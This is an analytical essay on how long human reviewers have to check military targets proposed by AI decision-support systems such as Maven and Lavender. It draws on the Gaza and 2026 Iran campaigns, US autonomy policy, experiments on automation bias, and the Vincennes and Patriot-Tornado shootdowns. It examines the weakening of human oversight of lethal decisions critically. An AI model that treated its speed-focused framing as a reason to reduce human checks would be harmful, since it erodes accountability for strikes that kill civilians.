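# Human Review Time in Military Targeting and Responsibility for Wrongful Strikes

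## What is human review of a target, and what counts as a wrongful strike?

Human review of a target is the checking that people in an armed force do before a strike. Analysts check whether the intelligence is right, lawyers check whether the law of armed conflict permits the attack, and a commander decides whether to strike. Finding and describing targets used to take much of the time. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that work that once took a large staff weeks can now take a few people minutes. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), it used AI tools to synthesize intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages, which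 are plans that match forces and weapons to targets.

When a military identifies targets faster, people may have less time to check each one. This matters most when a strike hits the wrong building or family, because someone then has to work out what went wrong and whether anyone broke a rule.

### One target, from database to damage assessment

A hypothetical warehouse on the edge of a town enters the US targeting process as a record in an intelligence database. The record lists its coordinates, its function ("missile storage"), the sources behind that label and the date someone last checked it. An analyst who sees that the record is out of date can have it corrected or removed. A strike is easiest to prevent at this stage because nobody has proposed one yet.

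An analyst then nominates the warehouse as a target. She compiles a folder of imagery and other intelligence and explains how destroying the building would serve the commander's aims. If the case looks weak, she can drop it.

In the next stage, vetting, analysts test the intelligence in the folder. They check whether it identifies the right building, whether the building still holds missiles, and how good the sources are. They can reject the nomination or send it back for more work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, set the standards for this stage in a 230-page document. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the document's warning, printed in bold, that poor diligence can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions".

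A military lawyer then checks whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective, whether it is on the list of places that forces must not strike, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Staff estimate that harm beforehand from the weapon's effects and the buildings nearby. A US military lawyer advises the commander, so an objection stops the strike only if the commander accepts it.

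The commander can approve the strike, refuse it, delay it until night when fewer people are around, or ask for new imagery. Fecteau cites the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, under which commanders keep final approval and decide how much risk to accept.

After a strike is approved, the order goes to the people who will fire. A pilot or drone operator watching the site can still hold fire if they see children at the gate. If a missile is launched from hundreds of kilometres away, there may be nobody watching the site, and only some models can be diverted in flight. After the strike, analysts assess the damage. They can stop a second strike on the same site and correct the record.

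The *review window* is the time from when a person is shown a target to the last moment they can stop the strike. Each person in the chain has a different window. For the same warehouse, the vetting analyst might have days and the pilot a few seconds. The window is only an upper limit on the time they spend checking the target. A commander with one hour to review forty files has an average of ninety seconds for each, and may spend far less on some.

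Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that the last step gets too much attention, because it is far too late in the process when an AI system asks a person to approve or veto a particular strike. The warehouse example partly supports this, since other people (or their software) have chosen the building, the label and the pictures before the file reaches the commander. But a late check still catches things that only show up late, such as people arriving at the site.

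### Planned and short-notice targeting

The warehouse is an example of *deliberate* targeting. It does not move, planners know about it in advance, and the strike is scheduled. *Dynamic* targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the schedule or that nobody expected, such as a truck that drives out of the warehouse carrying a launcher. The U.S. Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* shows that its doctrine has a separate section for each.

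The Army's targeting sequence has four steps: decide, detect, deliver, assess. Joint forces, in which several services fight together, use six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* links most of the new automation projects, including the US military's Project Maven and Israel's Gospel system, to the joint sequence. For the truck, much of the legal check and the approval has to happen during the "target" step, while someone keeps the truck in view.

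Some targets can be struck only for a short time. In the 1991 Gulf War, Fecteau recalls, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before US forces could hit them. Staffs prepare for such cases by writing rules of engagement, drawing up no-strike lists and delegating authority in advance, so a quick decision to strike a moving target is not proof of carelessness. A warehouse stays in place and does not itself require a fast decision, but a list of several hundred warehouses can still force reviewers to decide quickly on each one.

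### Software that proposes and weapons that choose

A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, such tools combine intelligence, identify and track objects and people, compare courses of action, estimate collateral damage and assess the results of strikes within the targeting cycle. Software can therefore contribute to nearly every stage of targeting the warehouse, including the harm estimate the lawyer relies on.

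An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Pentagon also defines *semi-autonomous weapons*, which may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The same weapon could fall into either category, depending on how a military chooses to operate it. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, for example, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

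Critics see a blur on the software side as well. An algorithm that flags someone's daily movements as suspicious has already shaped the decision, argues the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, and people may question the output less because it rests on data. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* shows how far the confusion extends to the rules themselves, while Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that turning a complex judgment into a numerical score can steer commanders toward the machine's choice. These are serious points about influence. They do not turn the software into an autonomous weapon, because a person who can refuse still stands between the recommendation and the strike. The retired Air Force general David Deptula drew the line in much the same place when he told Task & Purpose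 that AI "supporting the kill chain" differs from AI controlling it. (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

A reviewer is *in the loop* if no strike happens until they approve it, and *on the loop* if the system goes ahead unless they step in. If the review window runs out before the reviewer responds, the strike goes ahead only if the reviewer is on the loop.

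Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with autonomous weapons that an operator supervises. Neither phrase specifies which step the person handles, how much they can see, or for how long. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites legal scholars who use "the loop" for algorithmic decision-making processes in general. In that sense, the analyst who vets the target folder and the commander who approves the strike are both in the loop.

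### What US policy requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires that people using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force, but sets no minimum review time. CSIS noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

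"Appropriate" has no formal definition either. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. One factor in determining that level is the time available to engage, so a shorter window can count as a reason for accepting less human judgment, though one might expect the need for judgment to determine the length of the window. Allied wording is no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

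A larger gap is that the directive governs weapon systems, and a program that draws up a target list is not clearly a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who calls that a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover such software.

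The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace and asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent friendly fire, and whether anyone had analysed the risks of changing the rules so fast. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated directive appears to have come out by early December 2026, which would leave the 2023 text in force. The memorandum is of little help on strikes because its section on accountability deals with free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties.

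The Pentagon has meanwhile changed its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that all the services share. It approved the new version in April 2026 but has not released it. Bloomberg reported the change on 25 June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, describes that report and Craig Douglas Albert's article about the doctrine for the defence website War on the Rocks. According to this second-hand account, the doctrine includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and treats them as an evolution from systems with a human in the loop.

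Wondrasek takes this to mean that commanders now monitor strikes that AI starts. But "actions" could mean firing a weapon or sending a drone back for a second look, and the public cannot tell which without the text. The doctrine also reportedly includes a warning against relying too much on AI output. According to Wondrasek, Albert is concerned that oversight means little when people under time pressure approve recommendations mechanically, and that a directive about weapons does not cover errors made earlier in the chain.

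### Mistaken strikes, unlawful strikes and two kinds of responsibility

A *wrongful strike* is a strike on people or objects that were not lawful targets, or one that caused unlawful harm. "Mistaken strike" is the safer term where nobody has established that the attack was unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take *feasible precautions*, the practicable steps to verify targets and spare civilians. An attacker can take these precautions and still make a mistake. A strike can also be unlawful without being a mistake, as when a commander knowingly orders an attack on a working hospital with no military use.

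On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul destroyed a white Toyota. The Pentagon defended the attack in the following days, but Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* set out signs that it had killed ten civilians and that its target had been an aid worker. The Air Force inspector general later found a mistake but no violation of law. The Pentagon declined to release the investigation report because it was classified, as Just Security recounted in 2026, so the public did not see most of the evidence behind the legal conclusion.

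*Legal responsibility* is the liability of a person, state or company under criminal, international or civil law. *Forensic responsibility* is what an investigation can show, from evidence, about whose act, omission or design choice contributed to the strike. Reformers sometimes ask for both. For example, an article in Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigations modeled on those in civil aviation and, separately, for liability under a treaty.

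Suppose the warehouse had become a clinic two years before the strike. The *decision record*, the stored data on what the system proposed and what the reviewer saw and did, survives intact. It shows that a software update had removed the "last checked" date from the screen. The reviewer compared the label with an old picture, saw that they matched and approved the target. The lawyer and the commander relied on the same screen. Investigators can identify the design change and the team that made it, but a prosecutor may still have no case, because a war crime requires a *mental element*, a state of mind such as intent or knowledge, and nobody in the chain knew about the clinic.

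Suppose instead that the decision record is gone, and that the clinic had been on the force's own no-strike list for a year. The state will find it hard to argue that it took feasible precautions, since its forces had the information and fired anyway. But without the record, investigators can't tell whether the software failed to display the warning, the analyst overlooked it, or the commander saw it and went ahead.

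## How long do reviewers have?

There is little public evidence of how long people spend checking targets. One Israeli intelligence officer told a journalist that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. US officials have released counts of strikes in Iran and said that humans make the decisions, but they do not appear to have published any review times. Most other public figures measure something else, such as how fast software moves a target through the targeting process.

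### The 20-second check in Gaza

Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, the +972 Magazine and Local Call article that reported the 20-second figure. They said the Lavender program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In earlier wars, an officer who proposed killing someone at home had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior operative, find his address and learn when he would be there. This was workable when the targets were a few dozen commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, and at its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people.

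About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's picks by hand and judged 90% of them correct. From then on, the officers said, they could adopt its output without examining the raw intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. Because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, he checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. If so, the strike could proceed, subject to a separate check on expected harm to civilians.

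The 20 seconds cover only one step, and only for men whom Lavender had marked as junior militants. Another officer told Abraham that a senior commander did justify an officer's time. The figure does not apply to buildings, which a different system, the Gospel, proposed as targets.

The testimony is decent evidence that some officers made very short checks, but weak evidence for the average length of checks across the war. The six officers had first-hand experience, and B. described his own work in unflattering terms. But he was estimating from memory, and all six are anonymous. Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims, and Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the Israeli military used such tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

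The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account on the day it appeared. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF did not say in either document how long any of these steps takes.

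Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had said publicly. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". According to Abraham, the same officer insisted that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts at least partly compatible. That seems right, because the IDF is describing its rules while the officers are describing what they did under them, and listening to a voice for 20 seconds is still a human check, though a limited one.

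By B.'s own figures, ninety checks of 20 seconds take half an hour, so the number of targets does not seem to have forced him to rush. Unless other duties filled the rest of his shift, he had time to look for longer. He attributed the short checks to the army's growing confidence in the system. The time available for review was probably longer still, because officers put the men into tracking software that sent an alert when one of them came home, and hours or days could pass between the check and the bombing.

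### A thousand decisions an hour

The US figures that most resemble review times come from the development of the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, and the software company Palantir later built the wider system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map that combines many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024) and draws yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft or launchers that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Maven is a decision-support system, and people are supposed to validate its labels.

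The Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated US targeting cell from the Iraq war, which had used more than 2,000. Army leaders then hoped that firing units could make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss a target.

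One person making all thousand decisions in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, and twenty people sharing them would have 72 seconds. But Probasco doesn't say how many people would make the decisions, and dismissing an obvious false alarm takes far less thought than approving a strike, so we can't infer a particular review time from the goal. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (2023) mentions a "1,000 Decisions an hour exercise" in June 2023 and describes its purpose as assuring the corps's data readiness. The exercise seems to have tested data systems more than human judgment.

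The same article contains one of the few official figures for a formal review. In an exercise, the corps showed that it could complete the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process within two hours, though that may include a good deal of waiting. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that a "target pass" now took less than a minute, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gave the hourly goal in its headline. A target may have been checked at length before the one-minute pass, or not at all.

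### The tempo in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Sources differ on whether the first day's figure of roughly 1,000 counts targets struck or targets suggested. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the figure of 1,000 strikes to The Washington Post. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, the Anthropic model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

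The thousand suggestions and the thousand strikes may not have been the same targets, because reviewers can reject suggestions and forces can strike targets that planners chose long before the war. If they were the same, people rejected almost nothing that day. Nobody has published evidence that they were the same.

Later counts are more consistent, though nearly all of them come from the US government. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that over 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, gave a total of more than 5,500 on 11 March (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House campaign total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. Foreign Policy In Focus puts the total at 13,500 and writes that Maven supported almost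 all of the strikes. By these counts, the pace fell from about 1,000 on the first day to an average of about 460 a day over the first twelve days and 290 a day over the next twenty-six.

"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper said in the 11 March video, while AI could cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. In April he said again that humans are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. He did not say which processes now take seconds, and his wording covers tasks as different as sifting radar data and approving a strike.

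Others disagree about what happened in between, but they also give no measurements. Fecteau, writing from inside the Army in Global Security Review, rejects the idea that people approve strikes in seconds with no meaningful review. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a Washington hearing in September.

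### From strikes per day to minutes per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That is a review time only if one person checks every target, never sleeps and starts work when the war does. With more people, the average is:

*minutes per check = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) ÷ (targets × sign-offs per target)*

Twenty reviewers working twelve hours each have 14,400 minutes between them. That allows 14.4 minutes for each of a thousand targets, or 7.2 minutes per review if every target needs two sign-offs. The staffing numbers in the table are invented because the real ones are not public.

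| Assumptions | Average time per check |
|---|---|
| 1 reviewer for 24 hours, 1,000 targets, one sign-off | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers for 12 hours, 1,000 targets, one sign-off | 14.4 minutes |
| The same staff, two sign-offs | 7.2 minutes |
| The same staff, two sign-offs, 2,000 candidates of which half fail | 3.6 minutes |
| The same staff, two sign-offs, 342 targets (the 38-day daily average) | 21 minutes |
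| The same staff with ten days to prepare, two sign-offs, 1,000 targets | 72 minutes |

Estimated review time for the same opening day ranges from a minute and a half per target to more than an hour. The last row may be closest to how an opening day works. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed targets before operations began, although it is unclear whether it carried out the optional vetting of the underlying intelligence. Planned air operations are also slower than the strike counts suggest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning each day's sorties. But time to prepare does not guarantee a good check. US forces hit a school in Minab on the first day, apparently relying on outdated intelligence.

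Averages also hide bottlenecks. If a single commander has to approve all thousand strikes within the day, he has at most 86 seconds on average for each, however many analysts work below him. Two lawyers who split the day into twelve-hour shifts would also have at most 86 seconds per strike. Delegating approval to more commanders would allow more time for each decision, but would move those decisions to lower ranks.

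Reviewers also don't have to give every target the same amount of time. The twenty in the example could spend a minute approving each of 900 well-known military sites and still have two and a quarter hours for each of the other hundred. This would be sensible if they could tell in advance which hundred were doubtful, but a civilian building mislabeled as a well-known military site would get only a minute of review.

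This calculation for the Iran campaign would require the Pentagon to publish the number of candidate targets at each stage, including those that people rejected, and the date each came up for review. It would also have to publish the number of people at each stage, their hours and other duties, and how many had to sign off, with separate figures for planned and short-notice targets. The most useful data would be the times at which each reviewer opened a file, approved it and lost the ability to stop the strike. Those times would give direct measures of the review window and the time spent, and the shortest tenth of checks would be more informative than any average. The White House instead released a count by type of target: more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

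### Who sets the clock?

Sometimes the time for review is limited by how fast a weapon is travelling and how far away it is detected. Suppose a radar picks up a missile 300 kilometres away, travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second. It will land in 200 seconds, and the last chance to intercept it comes sooner. Hiring more reviewers would not add time. A better radar that detects the missile at 450 kilometres would add 100 seconds, so earlier spending can help, but the crew on duty has to work with the time it gets. In the early days of the war, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to Cooper, so air defence crews, including those operating Patriot batteries and Aegis ships, faced this problem daily.

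Mobile launchers, like the Scuds of 1991, limit review time in a similar way. When the target is a factory, or a house where a man sleeps every night, the attacker mostly decides how long reviewers have. Commanders decide how many targets to strike that day, how many people will check them and what counts as a check.

In the Gaza testimony, B. said superiors constantly shouted for more targets, and that on days when targets ran short the army lowered the score at which a person qualified as a target. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. One who defended the practice argued that there is no time in war to build a case against every target, and that a junior militant does not justify the manpower.

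The argument about manpower has some merit. Spending ten minutes on each of Lavender's 37,000 names would have kept twenty people busy in twelve-hour shifts for about 26 days. That is a real burden during a war, but not an impossible one for a large army. One officer called these men "garbage targets", which undercuts the claim of urgency, because waiting a day to check such an unimportant target would do little harm.

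Staffing is also a decision, often made years earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field that had withered over two decades, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal warning that the Pentagon had underfunded oversight of lethal decisions.

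The start of a war involves both kinds of pressure. Attackers want to hit air defences and commanders before they move, which leaves little time to review targets once the first missile lands. But the side that strikes first usually picks the date, so it can finish checking fixed sites beforehand.

Software that gathers data faster can give staff more time to analyse each target, or let them process more targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose each target took 100 minutes, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to 7. A commander could keep the same pace and have 93 minutes of analysis per target, or keep the analysis at 3 minutes and process ten times as many targets.

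### The military case for speed

American commanders mostly argue for speed as an advantage over the enemy. Cooper wants leaders to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg, in a March memo that CSIS quotes, wrote of preserving a "decision advantage". The Army's V Corps aims for "decision dominance", and DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* calls "radical compression of the decision-making cycle" the main benefit of AI there. The practical argument, as Klare reports it, is that Iran cannot rebuild what it has lost if US forces find and strike new targets quickly enough.

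They also argue that speed protects their own people. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). This is probably their best example, because a pilot who learns of a missile battery that much sooner has more time to decide how to respond.

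CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour, and the IDF said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage. Both claims are plausible if the time saved goes into checking, but without review times or error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The early results in Iran gave the argument some support. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that by 10 March Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. The longer record is worse. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still striking US forces in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. That criticism applies less to strikes on launchers and air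 defences, where a delay could get people killed the same day, than to strikes on the 1,450 industrial targets, most of which presumably would not have moved by the next day.

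## What can a reviewer catch in the time available?

Whether a minute is enough to check a target depends mostly on what is wrong with it. A reviewer can reject a supposed barracks in a second if the picture shows swings and a slide. But if the barracks became a school after a satellite took the picture, more time studying it won't reveal the mistake.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

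*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, set out the best-known account of it in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). In her model, a person has to perceive the relevant facts, understand what they mean together, and predict what will happen next.

In the case of the warehouse that had become a clinic, the reviewer has to notice the ambulance in the yard and the old date on the label. She then has to realise that together they probably mean the building has changed hands, and work out that patients will be inside when the missile arrives at ten in the morning. If she never sees the date, she has little reason to wonder about the rest.

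Software such as Maven helps most with perceiving objects, but the yellow box it draws around a truck doesn't show who is inside or where they are going.

A driver who has been reading while the car steered itself must build the same kind of awareness before taking over. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, people placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgments were still improving at 20. Drivers need those speeds to project where the other cars will be. In an earlier simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers five seconds' warning to take over and others seven. The drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally reacted worse.

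The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites the 2017 study in a 2026 paper that proposes a five-second legal minimum before an autonomous weapon fires. ARI writes that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven seconds. That roughly fits the study's results for the cars' positions but not for their speeds. We can also infer little from the driving results about targeting folders, which are harder to interpret than a three-lane road. The results are more relevant to pilots and air defence crews, who also have to make sense of a moving scene in seconds.

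### When the software is wrong

A reviewer who spots a problem also has to be willing to disagree with the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer who approves the clinic as a target because the software labels it a warehouse commits an error of commission. A reviewer who ignores an ambulance because the software did not flag it commits an error of omission.

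*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured errors of commission among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and it was right or wrong at random.

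In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those figures are low partly because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues used a model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Someone whose first answer was wrong, and who then heard the AI agree, had no reason to switch and so did not count as having followed bad advice. The 92% figure for cadets is therefore not the share of errors they catch. The public had also scored only 52% in the practice rounds, about what guessing would achieve, while the cadets had scored 77%. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft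 probably doesn't explain all of it.

The cadets' caution may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they did not test that. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a military that oversells its software to its officers can expect them to check it less.

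Both groups seemed to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is hard to interpret because the trial counts suggest that it includes trials in which people were already right and had no reason to switch.

The experiment does not show how much the time limit mattered, because the researchers varied it together with how much of the aircraft people could see and gave no separate results for 7 and 10 seconds. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation. With targeting software, the label usually comes first, which gives reviewers less chance to form their own view.

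*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports a much worse result on a harder task. Participants played a drone operator. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark and said whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

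The most likely reason for the difference is that the West Point participants could check the aircraft against the guide in the easier rounds, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to weigh against a confident adviser. This is an inference, because the two experiments differ in other ways too, but it fits two real engagements in which crews had minutes or less and shot down the wrong aircraft.

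### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The most detailed official account of the crew's decisions is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

The flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats, turning hard at 30 knots with one of its guns jammed. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, received a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use, and announced that it was an F-14. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment aimed at the airfield. One officer suggested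 it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was 20 miles away, his air-warfare officer asked to shoot, but Rogers held off because the ship had not picked up the electronic emissions he would expect from an attacker. His own display stayed on the boats, which he thought were the greater danger.

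Until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the crew gave Rogers its correct range and altitude. Then a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, when it was climbing and his own console would have shown that. The air-warfare officer had the same reading on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. He later said he had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

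In his review of the investigation, General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, gave three figures for the time available. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and he took less than one minute to decide. All three are reasonable answers to how long he had, but only the last describes the time in which he gave the aircraft his full attention.

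A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist pointed to stress, fatigue and *scenario fulfilment* to explain why the petty officer had misread the altitude. In scenario fulfilment, a person who expects an attack rejects information that doesn't fit. The senior reviewers disagreed about how much his error mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was low enough to attack either way. Crist gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

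Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine, but the official record does not support their claim that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner. Crowe noted that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that this remained a human judgment. Aegis did have the correct altitude, but the crew relied on one another's spoken reports instead of reading it.

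Poor display design made this more likely. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time, so they had to find it on a smaller console. Crowe recommended putting the most important data on the large screens.

Rogers gained around two minutes by waiting while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 9, at five or six miles a minute. His information got worse during those minutes, because the false reports of a descent began. A two-second look at the correct altitude reading would probably have done more good than another minute of listening to the same people. Given Crowe's argument, though, we cannot know that it would have stopped him from firing.

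### The Patriot and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second jet's transponder had a fault that the crew did not know about. As the jet began its descent, a US Army Patriot air defence battery detected it. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery.

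The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, including many that Iraq was not known to have. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. A US Central Command investigation, reported in the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

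According to the British inquiry, the crew had "about one minute" to decide. ARI says less than ten seconds passed from detection to impact and cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), but that report contains no such figure. The closest it comes is a general's complaint about "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". ARI's interval should also be longer than the inquiry's, since it includes the missile's flight. The inquiry's figure is therefore the one to use.

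The correction matters because ARI argues that a crew with ten seconds or less could not have overridden the system. A crew with a minute could have waited, and would probably have seen the computer reclassify the track, since the Tornado's flight path was changing as it came in to land. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

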